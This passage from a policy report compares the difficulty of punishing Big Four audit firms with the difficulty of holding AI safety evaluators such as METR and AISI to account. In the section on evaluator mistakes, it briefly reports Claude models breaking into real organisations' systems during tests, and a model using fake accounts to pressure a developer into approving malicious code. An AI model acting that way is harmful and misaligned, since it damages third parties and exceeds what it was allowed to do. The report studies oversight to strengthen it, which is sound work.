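KPMG's own partners and staff would be the obvious people to finish the audits, but their contracts might prevent it. In 2019 one of the Big Four told the CMA that it put partners who left for a competitor on 12 months' leave, then barred them for another 12 months from competing for the same business. A collapsing firm might release its people from such terms, but someone would have to negotiate the release as the April deadline approached.

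Most of the staff would probably follow their clients to the other three large firms. Merger law might not prevent that, because the CMA could review the sale of a whole audit practice to a rival but might not be able to intervene if partners and staff moved gradually. British insolvency law puts creditors' interests first, so an administrator would have reason to accept the highest bid even if it came from Deloitte, EY or PwC.

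Regulators could extend the filing deadline, as the SEC did for Andersen's clients in 2002. An extension gives a company time to look for an auditor but does not guarantee that it will find one. Meanwhile, investors have to trade on unaudited figures. Loan agreements also often require audited accounts by a set date, and a securities regulator cannot change those deadlines.

### American proposals

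The US Treasury appointed an advisory committee to study the future of the auditing profession. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, and Donald Nicolaisen, the SEC's chief accountant at the time of the KPMG settlement, led it. The committee's *Final Report of the Advisory Committee on the Auditing Profession* (2008) appeared on 6 October, during the banking crisis.

The committee wanted someone to monitor the risks that could destroy a large audit firm, and a way to preserve and rehabilitate a firm in trouble. It also recommended that the larger firms give the PCAOB their own audited accounts, in confidence, from 2011, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing advisory committee approves recommendations*. These accounts would show how large a lawsuit a firm could absorb. They would be less useful as a warning of a collapse like Andersen's, because a firm can have healthy accounts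 until its clients start to leave.

Rehabilitation would spare clients the search for a new auditor, so it would avoid most of the problems in the KPMG example, but it also carries the greatest risk of moral hazard.

Peterson and Kring later suggested that regulators consider the Big Four when they decide which institutions are systemically important, a label American law applies to the largest banks. Francine McKenna, a journalist who covers the firms, pointed out that the label could force the Big Four to publish their finances and a "living will", a plan for winding a firm down in an orderly way.

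When auditors have closed, the SEC has decided case by case what their clients must do. It gave Andersen's clients more leeway than those of BF Borgers, so a Big Four client cannot tell from these cases how much time it would get.

### Would a cap on lawsuits keep firms alive?

The audit firms' preferred safeguard was a legal limit on how much they could owe for a bad audit. Accountancy Age's *Levitt offers crumb of comfort to auditors* (2008) reported that Cynthia Fornelli, director of the Center for Audit Quality, warned the Treasury committee that many of its other recommendations would be unworkable unless it dealt with liability. Compliance Week's *Treasury no consensus on limiting auditor liability* reported that the committee could not agree whether the firms needed limits, or whether limits would help or harm investors.

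EY's experience in Britain shows why firms want a cap on their liability. In 2002 the insurer Equitable Life sued EY for more than £2 billion, which EY's insurance could not have covered. Until Equitable Life dropped the case in 2005, anyone joining the partnership risked losing their capital. EY told the CMA that it had great difficulty attracting new staff during this period, especially partners. With a cap, new partners would have known the most they could lose.

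Suppose an audit firm can pay $600 million and survive, or $1 billion if it closes and hands over everything it has, and investors win a $3 billion judgment against it. Without a cap on damages, the investors collect at most $1 billion and the firm closes. With a $600 million cap, the firm survives and the investors collect up to $400 million less. A cap of $1 billion or more would not save the firm, so any cap low enough to save it reduces what the investors hurt by the bad audit can collect.

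A cap can also make careful auditing unprofitable. Suppose extra checks costing $8 million a year would reduce the annual chance of such a judgment from 2 percent to 1 percent. Without a cap, the checks save the firm an average of $10 million a year (1 percent of $1 billion), which is more than they cost. With the cap, they save only $6 million, so a firm that cared only about money would skip them. Partners also care about their reputations and jobs, which makes them more careful than such a firm would be, with or without a cap.

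Whether a cap is worth these drawbacks depends partly on how likely a ruinous lawsuit is. Talley (2006), in *Cataclysmic Liability Risk Among Big Four Auditors*, considered the risk real but thought that both sides of the debate had ignored the questions that would settle it, including how well markets and regulators already deter bad audits, how much harm the loss of another firm would do, and whether a new competitor would replace it. *The Potential for Catastrophic Auditor Litigation* (2013) used the firms' own disclosures about settlements, legal costs and finances, and found that the probability of catastrophic litigation against one of the Big Four was low in absolute terms.

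A low probability of failure weakens the case for a contingency plan much less than it weakens the case for a liability cap, which would reduce investors' compensation in every large case. If each of the four firms had a 0.5 percent chance of ruin in any year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one within 20 years would be 1 − 0.995⁸⁰, or about 33 percent.

A liability cap would also have done little for Andersen, which lost its clients after a criminal charge rather than a ruinous judgment. The Big Four told the CMA that the biggest threat to an audit firm was damage to its own reputation or that of another major firm in its network. A cap would leave most of that threat in place.

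### Britain considers taking control of a failing firm

The CMA's 2019 study set out a much more detailed plan. By then the Financial Reporting Council had persuaded the six largest firms to draw up contingency plans, but the arrangement was voluntary and would not have stopped a failed Big Four firm's clients from moving to the other three.

The CMA worried that a regulator might punish a large firm too lightly for fear of losing it, but found no evidence that the FRC had done so. The FRC's fines had been less than 0.5 percent of a British firm's annual revenue, far too small to threaten its survival. The CMA thought this fear could matter more if penalties increased and smaller firms failed to grow.

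The regulator proposed to regularly collect financial information from the large firms and talk to their lenders and clients. If a firm showed signs of distress, it would have to identify the cause and write a turnaround plan. If the plan was not enough, the regulator might put a turnaround specialist on the firm's executive board with the power to veto decisions. As a last resort, it might take control of the audit practice. This might require a special insolvency law that put companies' choice of auditor ahead of creditors' interests. Smaller firms would prepare to take over some of a failed firm's clients and staff.

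The CMA said that a firm whose audits were poor throughout should be allowed to fail. It wanted partners to share the cost of any rescue, so each large firm would ring-fence some of its partners' capital and pay it out only if the turnaround succeeded.

### Why an audit firm is harder to rescue than a bank

The CMA took some of these ideas from banking. When a bank fails, the authorities can take it over, often during a weekend, and transfer its deposits and sound loans to another bank. Shareholders and some creditors bear the losses. Deposit insurance gives most customers little reason to panic, and borrowers still owe their debts whoever owns the bank.

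The CMA suggested that a regulator could divide an audit firm in a similar way, into a "good practice" and a "bad practice". PwC did something like this in Japan in 2006, when it opened Aarata beside the suspended ChuoAoyama. A regulator can transfer a loan by order, but a good practice has value only if auditors agree to work there and clients agree to hire them. Deloitte told the CMA that a failing firm might have little value left if people and clients chose to leave.

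Ring-fenced capital would give partners a reason to stay, though perhaps not a strong enough one. Suppose a partner would forfeit £500,000 in the ring-fenced fund by leaving for a large rival, but could earn £200,000 more there. Staying pays only if the partner thinks the turnaround has more than a 40 percent chance of success. Each departure makes success less likely, so a few early resignations could persuade everyone else to go.

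News of a rescue could start those resignations. The CMA acknowledged that if the regulator's involvement became public, the news could cause the collapse the regulator was trying to prevent. Banking regulators face the same danger and can reassure customers with a guarantee, but no one can guarantee that investors will trust an auditor's signature.

Losing an audit firm is less dangerous than losing a bank in one respect, because audit firms do not hold their clients' money. In its white paper of March 2021, the UK government rejected letting a regulator take over an audit firm, saying that auditors do not guard deposits or run essential infrastructure. It also doubted that a regulator would do better than the firm's partners or international network, and did not want to restrict where staff could work or which auditor a company could choose.

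### The plan that remained

The government wanted to stop the clients of a failed Big Four firm from all moving to the other three. If one of the four collapsed, the regulator could impose a market share cap that reserved some of its audits for smaller firms. The government expected staff to "go where the work goes", so the smaller firms would gain experienced auditors as well as clients.

The final version came in May 2022 from BEIS, the business department. The table shows how the plan changed.

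| Power for the regulator | CMA, 2019 | White paper, 2021 | Final plan, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require financial information from firms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make a firm deal with threats to its survival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make firms hold a financial reserve | Ring-fenced partner capital | Minimum capital and insurance considered | Dropped |
| Take control of a failing firm | Possibly | Rejected | Not included |
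| Keep clients from moving to the other large firms | Mainly persuasion and incentives | Market share cap | Market share cap |

The government abandoned a minimum insurance requirement because firms could not buy enough cover. Large audit firms partly insure themselves through companies they own, often overseas, and the white paper described these arrangements as opaque. The new powers would at least have let the regulator see them.

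The share cap would have forced the regulator to choose between speed and competition. Suppose a failed firm had 80 FTSE 350 clients and the regulator reserved 20 of them for smaller firms. The smaller firms audited only about 45 FTSE 350 companies in 2024, so they would have to take on more than 40 percent more of these audits within months. BEIS's *Market Study on Statutory Audit Services* (2021) reports that some respondents to an earlier consultation thought smaller firms would struggle with the harder audits even if they gained staff. These respondents suggested letting staff join the remaining large firms to protect quality. That would get the accounts out sooner, but it would leave three dominant firms instead of four.

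All of the Big Four asked for a liability cap during the 2021 consultation. The government refused. It said a cap would limit compensation for companies and shareholders, and was unnecessary given its other measures, which it dropped four years later.

### The end of the bill, January 2026

The Labour government had promised the necessary legislation in 2024. On 19 January 2026 Blair McDougall, the minister responsible, told Parliament's business committee that the government would not go ahead with the main package. McDougall (2026) said that some of the reforms would raise costs for business, that better auditing since Carillion's collapse had made the reforms less pressing, and that Parliament had little time. He still intended to give the FRC a proper basis in law "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

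The cost argument applies mainly to other parts of the bill, which would have extended regulation to more companies and made directors answerable for their reporting duties, according to ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026). Monitoring the audit firms is much cheaper. The CMA had expected the cost to be insignificant and suggested a levy on the firms to pay for it. By comparison, Gerakos and Syverson estimated American clients' losses from one firm's exit at more than $1 billion.

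Better audits make a failure less likely, which supports McDougall's second reason, but they do not help a company whose auditor has just closed. A week earlier, Richard Moriarty, the FRC's chief executive, had argued that the government should act in "peacetime", before the next scandal, according to Board Agenda.

Investors and professional bodies also objected. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said the decision put Britain's reputation for "gold standard" accounting at risk (Hinks, *Ditching audit reform 'risks UK reputation'*, 2026). Shareholder and business groups told the government that more companies could collapse without adequate warning (Bloomberg Law, *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses*, 2026). These critics worried mostly about failing companies rather than failing auditors, and the part of the plan that dealt with losing a large audit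 firm got little attention.

In *The government is wrong to ditch plans*, written for the Institute for Government think tank, Gill accepts that the FRC has improved since 2018 but says it cannot give itself the powers it lacks. The FRC gets nearly 40 percent of its income from voluntary contributions by those it regulates, and it has no powers to promote competition in auditing. John Kingman, who reviewed the FRC for the government in 2018, told MPs that it had to work "through persuasion rather than through power" against large vested interests.

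The FRC can still fine audit firms, bar them from audit work and monitor the market. It has asked the largest firms for contingency plans, but it did not get the proposed powers to make a firm fix a weak plan or to limit how many of a failed firm's clients the other three could take. It might be able to demand a better plan as a condition of registration. But if one of the Big Four refused, the FRC's strongest response would be to stop it from auditing large companies, which is the event the plan was meant to prepare for.

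## Whether an AI evaluator could be punished today

An AI evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, such organisations will act like financial accounting firms. In late 2026, however, they have little of the Big Four's protection from punishment, because a developer can usually drop an evaluator and still release its models. Public authorities have few ways to punish an evaluator for bad work, though.

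### What evaluators do

Most evaluators test what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some test what it tends to do, for example whether it deceives its users. A few check a developer's own account of the risks.

METR, an American non-profit, reviewed one of these accounts in October 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had concluded that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were still limited, not that Anthropic's training or safeguards were sound. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling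 out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. An auditor could not properly give an opinion on a company's accounts after only reading a draft of them, without inspecting records or questioning staff.

METR has worked with more developers and had deeper access in other projects. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them. In October Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026),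 but it can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to tell readers this and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

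### How many can do the work

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, but does not give a total. It also describes a small number of government bodies, mainly Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Employees of METR and Apollo Research, who have an interest in more evaluation, helped write the paper, but it describes their field as immature.

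The number of capable evaluators depends on how much they need to see.

| Type of work | What the evaluator sees | Who has done it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a released model | Its answers to questions | Many organisations |
| Deeper tests, often before release | Early versions, versions with fewer safeguards, or some of the model's written reasoning | AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo Research |
| Review of a developer's risk report | Unpublished analysis | METR and a few others |
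| Work inside a developer | Internal tools and staff | METR, with Accenture due to follow |
| An audit that could rule out serious deception by the developer | Almost everything | Nobody |

More organisations are entering the field. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, one whose staff work inside the developer. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But money and access do not guarantee good tests, and Accenture has yet to prove itself in this role.

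### What the law allows

Regulators judge an audit firm's work against published auditing standards, but AI evaluators have only the beginnings of such standards. Brundage and colleagues note that the criteria for passing a test are often implicit, and that a model might behave worse than it did in testing. So if a model turns out to be dangerous, that is weak evidence that its evaluator was careless.

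California has taken the first steps towards licensing AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One of them, AB 1405, requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that unregistered people may not carry out "covered" audits from that date. A covered audit is one that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so the ban may not apply to tests that developers commission voluntarily.

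The other law, SB 813, directs the state to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". According to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), California must certify them by 2028. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the scheme as voluntary. An earlier version of the idea would have given developers who joined some protection from lawsuits, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). A separate California law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

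Other states are less advanced:

- Virginia has ordered a study of verification organisations, according to Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for them.
- Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot.
- A bill in the New York State Senate would set rules for third-party verifiers and have a state office review them every year.
- A Minnesota Legislature bill would create a licence.
- An Ohio Legislature bill would let the attorney general license verification organisations, and also revoke their licences, according to a political party's summary, *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations*.

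Congress could override these schemes before they take effect. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have displaced a significant amount of state law.

The European Union's AI Act provides for licensed assessors, called notified bodies, and national authorities can suspend them or withdraw their status. But these bodies assess certain high-risk products, not general-purpose models such as Claude. A voluntary code of practice covers the most capable of those models. Developers that sign it promise to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The code gives no one the power to ban an evaluator.

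### What happens when an evaluator makes a mistake

AI evaluators have no licence to revoke, so authorities have to rely on general law. Prosecutors could charge an evaluator with a crime, and anyone it harmed could sue. Governments can also replace the leaders of their own institutes.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic notified the victims and searched 481 million records for similar cases. An audit firm's regulator could have opened a case against the firm over an error this serious, but the partner had no equivalent regulator.

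Responsibility was also shared. The partner built the tests, but Anthropic judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned and ran the models without the safeguards used on its public products. A regulator would have had to decide how much of the harm was the evaluator's fault.

Government evaluators make mistakes too. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). British ministers could order changes at AISI, but suspending it would stop the government's own tests.

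Evaluators also hold secrets they could lose. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

### Punishment by the developer

A developer can punish an evaluator much more simply, by withdrawing access. Brundage and colleagues found that access is at the developer's discretion, usually under a confidential contract. An evaluator that loses access can still test released models as an ordinary customer, but it can no longer examine unreleased models, read internal documents or question staff, which is work that few others can do.

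Withdrawing money can have a similar effect. METR's inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models. Stan reported that OpenAI paid for them. A small non-profit that had to buy its own tokens might have to drop the work. Accenture's investment of at least $1 billion over five years averages at least $200 million a year, which alone could pay for about 500 such inquiries annually.

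A developer can also weaken an evaluation without ending its relationship with the evaluator. It can grant access only days before a release, limit how many questions the evaluator may ask, or change the model during the test. Brundage and colleagues report all three problems, although some may be technical accidents.

A developer can use this power to punish honest criticism as easily as bad work. An American company can dismiss its auditor too, but it must report the change to the SEC and hire a replacement. A developer that drops its evaluator generally has to do neither. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot restrain Anthropic, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

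Publicity makes this harder than Gyges suggests. Anthropic has promised embedded evaluation and announced METR's role, so suddenly expelling METR after a critical report would look like retaliation. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, yet Anthropic gave METR more access five months later. But a developer under commercial pressure could ignore these reasons for restraint.

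### How evaluators compare with audit firms

Five features of the audit market made it dangerous to indict KPMG in 2005. AI evaluation has only some of them.

| Feature | Large audit firms | AI evaluators in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to buy the service | Present | Mostly absent, but growing |
| Few capable suppliers | Present | Present for work that needs inside access |
| Conflicts that rule out some suppliers | Present | Present, but with few binding rules |
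| Slow entry by new suppliers | Present | Partly present |
| Harm to clients if one closes | Severe | Slight, but growing |

The lack of a legal duty to use an outside evaluator matters most. When Andersen collapsed, its clients had to find another auditor before they could file audited accounts. If METR closed, Anthropic would lose a reviewer but could keep selling Claude. The public would lose more, because it relies on outsiders to check what developers say about their models.

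Even so, demand for evaluation is becoming firmer. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes further plans from state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and industry. Insurers and government buyers could also require audits, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for public procurement. A developer could then lose sales or insurance if its evaluator closed.

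Conflicts of interest already affect the few organisations with inside access. Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code, its programming tool, is at Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if the independence rules for accountants applied to it. Strict rules might therefore improve evaluations while leaving developers with fewer evaluators to choose from.

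Working inside one developer could also prevent an evaluator from working at another. Anthropic said it redacted METR's November assessment to remove information that could help other developers. A rival might hesitate to let in people who had seen that information, and Anthropic might object to their working there.

New evaluators can start more easily than a fifth large audit firm could. They do not need offices in dozens of countries, and anyone can demonstrate skill by testing released models. Gaining a developer's trust and building the security to protect its secrets take longer. An embedded team also learns how its developer works, so it becomes harder to replace each year, much as a company's long-standing auditor does.

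Growth in the AI evaluation market would not necessarily produce many equal competitors. Demand for product-safety testing eventually created a large industry, but Brundage and colleagues note that a few big organisations dominate it because they can spread the cost of laboratories and accreditation over many kinds of product.

### Why an evaluator is easy to drop

These facts support the view that evaluators have no significant protection from punishment. A developer can end an evaluator's work without breaking the law. Governments do not need to spare an evaluator to protect its clients, because they can carry on without it. Even the European code lets a developer go ahead if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

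Evaluators are also fragile. A fine that a Big Four firm could easily pay might close a small non-profit, and one publicly accused of carelessness could lose the trust it needs to keep its access. Regulators might therefore hesitate to punish an evaluator, though for a different reason than in the KPMG case. If the evaluator closed, developers would be less constrained and the public would know less about their models.

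### How mandatory testing could protect evaluators

The opposite view is that this weakness will disappear once the law requires outside tests. Suppose developers plan 36 major releases a year, each needing a test first, and four approved evaluators can each do ten tests a year. If a regulator closes one evaluator, capacity falls from 40 tests to 30, and six releases have to wait. Developers would then have a reason to defend a bad evaluator, and so would any government that wanted to use the delayed models.

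With *n* evaluators of equal size, a regulator can close one without causing delays only if the required tests use no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of total capacity. This limit is 75 percent for four evaluators and 90 percent for ten. In the example, the tests use 90 percent, so ten evaluators with the same total capacity could just absorb the loss. Conflicts of interest would lower these limits, because a developer could not use every evaluator that had spare capacity.

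Evaluators might then expect leniency because there were too few of them to lose one. The danger would be greatest if the law created demand faster than new evaluators could qualify. California's register could contribute to such a shortage if other state laws required many audits before enough auditors had registered.

A law that required testing could still let developers release a model untested when no evaluator was available, as the European code does. Regulators could then punish an evaluator without delaying any releases, but the public would bear the risk of the untested models, and developers would have less reason to help new evaluators get started.

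At present, the argument that an AI evaluator could easily be removed is stronger, because developers seldom have a legal duty to use one. That argument could weaken quickly, since lawmakers can require testing within one session, while an evaluator may need years to build the expertise and trust to do it.

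## Proposals to keep AI evaluators replaceable

If lawmakers require outside tests of AI systems, a regulator will need the power to punish a careless evaluator, and other evaluators will need enough spare capacity to take over its work. Proposals for AI have covered the power to punish more fully than the spare capacity. The PCAOB has had the power to revoke a large audit firm's registration for over 20 years, but this power has not made any of the Big Four easier to replace.

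### An oversight board for AI auditors

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit schemes in fields such as food safety, medicine and finance. It proposes an AI audit oversight board modeled on the PCAOB. The board would set standards and discipline auditors that broke them, and it could stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

They also saw benefits in letting a regulator choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. In a two-year trial they cite, environmental auditors reported more accurately when paid from a central fund than when paid by the companies they inspected. An AI evaluator paid this way could criticise a developer without risking its fees, though it would still need access to the developer's models.

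Raji and colleagues preferred accreditation to government licences for AI auditors. Accreditation certifies competence and usually comes from a private body. The researchers expected demand for AI audits to grow, and cited evidence that licensing reduces the supply of a service. Under their proposal, auditors could lose their credentials for serious violations, such as selling a company's information to its competitors.

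That threat would be credible for many of the systems the paper covers, such as hiring software and facial recognition. Academics, journalists and campaign groups have examined such systems from outside, and the paper's proposal would let a wide range of them seek accreditation. The threat is less credible for work inside the developers of the most capable models, because few organisations can do it. Raji and colleagues cite a finding that PCAOB inspections improved audits by pushing weaker auditors out of the market. But the Big Four all stayed, so the finding does not show that a board could remove a firm whose clients have few alternatives.

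An evaluator without accreditation could also keep working for any developer that did not require it. Revoking accreditation would then cause little disruption, but it would be a mild punishment.

### An "auditor of auditors"

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for the most capable models. It would be a non-profit, so it could pay more than a government agency, but a government would approve its standards. It could accredit evaluators, fine them, revoke their accreditation or refer serious cases to the authorities. It could check an audit by having a second evaluator repeat the work with the same access.

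The proposal also includes measures to keep the body independent. Several governments would appoint and remove its board members, its funding would come from varied sources, and many seats would go to people from outside the AI and auditing industries.

The body could revoke an evaluator's accreditation today without delaying many releases. That would change if governments adopted another of the paper's recommendations and required audits before buying AI for uses such as health and defence. An evaluator that lost its accreditation would then lose much more work. But if only three evaluators had the right accreditation, removing one could also delay purchases by hospitals or armed forces.

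Brundage and colleagues recognise that a small pool of auditors is a weakness. They want public reports on auditing capacity at least every quarter, and training that would bring in academic researchers. A regulator could use the reports to judge whether it could do without an evaluator. If it could not, it would need someone else to do the tests until the researchers were ready.

### The case for public capacity

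A government could employ some replacement evaluators itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes, eight American and one European. It rated each for the harm that outsiders could suffer, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies did more of the auditing where these ratings were high and a few companies dominated the industry. In aviation, for example, officials help write the rules, collect evidence and judge it, whereas private laboratories do most of this work for radio devices.

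The study found a pattern across nine cases but did not measure whether public auditors did better work. It still gives a sensible reason to use public auditors for AI tests that require secret information or access to a model's inner workings. Stein and colleagues would leave simpler tests of a model's answers and most reviews of a developer's management and security to private firms under public supervision.

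The study measures market concentration in the industry that auditors examine, not among the auditors. For AI, it assumes six developers, two with 25 percent of the market each and four with 12.5 percent each, which gives an index of 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5², or 1,875. A small number of developers should mean a manageable number of audits for a public body, but the index does not measure how many evaluators could do them. Accounting gets a low score despite the dominance of the Big Four, because the figures cover all accounting, tax and payroll firms. The study is therefore not evidence that governments step in when auditors are scarce.

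Stein and colleagues estimated how many people a public body would need by scaling staff numbers in other fields to an American AI industry with $25 billion in revenue.

| Field | Public audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
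| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They estimated, as a rough approximation, that a jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of audit staff. The nuclear figure comes from multiplying a team of about 40 by more than 30. The accounting figure includes two people at the SEC who deal with the PCAOB but leaves out the PCAOB's own staff. Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of models that need testing.

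The study's second method was to ask 11 specialists how many people each test would take. If the risks were high, four of the most demanding kinds of test could each occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. Together they would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. A hundred people working only on these tests could therefore examine 3 to 30 models a year.

Britain's AISI had just over that number, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, had substantially fewer resources. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. Britain has since expanded AISI's funding, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026). On these figures, Britain has the beginnings of a fallback, while the United States, where most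 of the leading developers are based, is further from having one.

### How much spare capacity is enough

A small public body could make a large evaluator easier to suspend. Suppose four evaluators can do 6, 5, 4 and 3 reviews a year, and developers need 14. The total capacity is 18, four more than developers need.

| Capacity of the suspended evaluator | Reviews the others can do | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
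| 6 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 | 13 | 1 |
| 4 | 14 | None |
| 3 | 15 | None |

Without a public body, the regulator can suspend either of the two smaller evaluators without delaying reviews, but suspending either of the larger ones causes delays. The larger evaluators could therefore expect more leniency. A public body able to do two reviews a year would prevent the delays in both cases. In general, the public body must be able to do all the reviews that the other private evaluators couldn't do if the largest were suspended.

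One conflict of interest can reopen the gap. Suppose one developer needs 10 of the 14 reviews, and the evaluator with a capacity of five cannot review that developer because it also sells the developer consulting. This delays no reviews while all four evaluators are working. If the regulator suspends the largest, the conflicted evaluator can do the other developers' four reviews but cannot use its remaining capacity for the large developer. The other two evaluators and the public body can do only 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 of the large developer's 10 reviews, so one review has to wait.

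Strict independence rules would disqualify more evaluators. Rules for accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An evaluator that earned equal fees from six developers would get 16.7 percent from each and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. They would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the developer under review but let other specialists keep theirs if they disclose them, because a complete ban could leave too few qualified people.

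The public body also has to keep its two places free, because filling them with routine reviews would leave it no spare capacity. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping some spare staff, or maintaining a list of accredited outside experts with contracts agreed in advance. Permanent staff could spend quiet periods on research or on repeating private evaluators' tests, as long as they could drop that work at short notice.

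### Two evaluators for each developer

A replacement evaluator could start sooner if it already knew the developer. Each developer could therefore use a lead evaluator and a second to do part of the work, much as joint audits give a company two auditors who know its accounts. Brundage and colleagues already expect organisations with different skills to share AI audits, and a lead auditor to be responsible for the result.

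In the example, reviewing everything twice in full would take 28 reviews, but the evaluators can do only 18. If each second review were a quarter of a full one, the total would be 14 × 1.25, or 17.5. That leaves almost no spare capacity in normal times, but during a suspension the other evaluators could stop their second reviews and concentrate on the 14 main ones. They would still need the public body if the largest evaluator closed.

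### Shared methods and records

New evaluators can save time by using common tools. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that making it an industry standard would significantly lower costs for new firms. But a fault in a shared tool could mislead every evaluator at once.

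A replacement evaluator also needs to know what the previous one did. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail for another organisation to repeat the work. Confidentiality agreements would have to let a successor see these records. Some test questions must stay secret from developers, who could otherwise train their models on the answers. If the regulator suspended an evaluator for inventing results, the successor would have to start again, as the new auditors of BF Borgers' clients did.

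### Penalties short of revocation

Penalties for financial auditors who break independence rules range from fines to being barred from the industry. AI regulators could use a similar range, with much smaller fines. But a ban on new clients might have little effect on an evaluator that already works for most of the leading developers.

Accreditation by speciality would allow a narrower penalty. Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme in which an evaluator could hold separate endorsements for subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. A regulator could withdraw the biosecurity endorsement after a bad biological test and let the evaluator continue its other work. This would preserve more of the field's capacity, but the regulator would still need another evaluator with the same speciality. Private evaluators tend to concentrate on particular risks, so a field with several evaluators may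 have only one or two for a given test.

Regulators could also punish the people responsible. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors might sign their findings, and cite evidence that this improved financial audits. Regulators would then know whom to suspend, and the rest of the organisation could keep working. In a large audit firm, another partner can usually take over, but an evaluator with 20 employees might have only four people who can lead reviews, so suspending one would remove a quarter of them.

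Personal penalties also don't reach managers who put the wrong person in charge or allow too little time, as Deloitte's managers did at Ligand. Such penalties could also drive specialists to better-paid jobs at developers. Brundage and colleagues warn that fear of lawsuits could make evaluators refuse the riskiest systems. They favour legal protection for honest work that follows good practice, which would still let regulators punish carelessness.

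### What the safeguards would cost

Every extra evaluator with inside access could leak information. Developers can reduce this risk by making evaluators work on company premises, or by showing each team only part of the material. But a second evaluator that has seen only part of the material is less prepared to take over the whole review.

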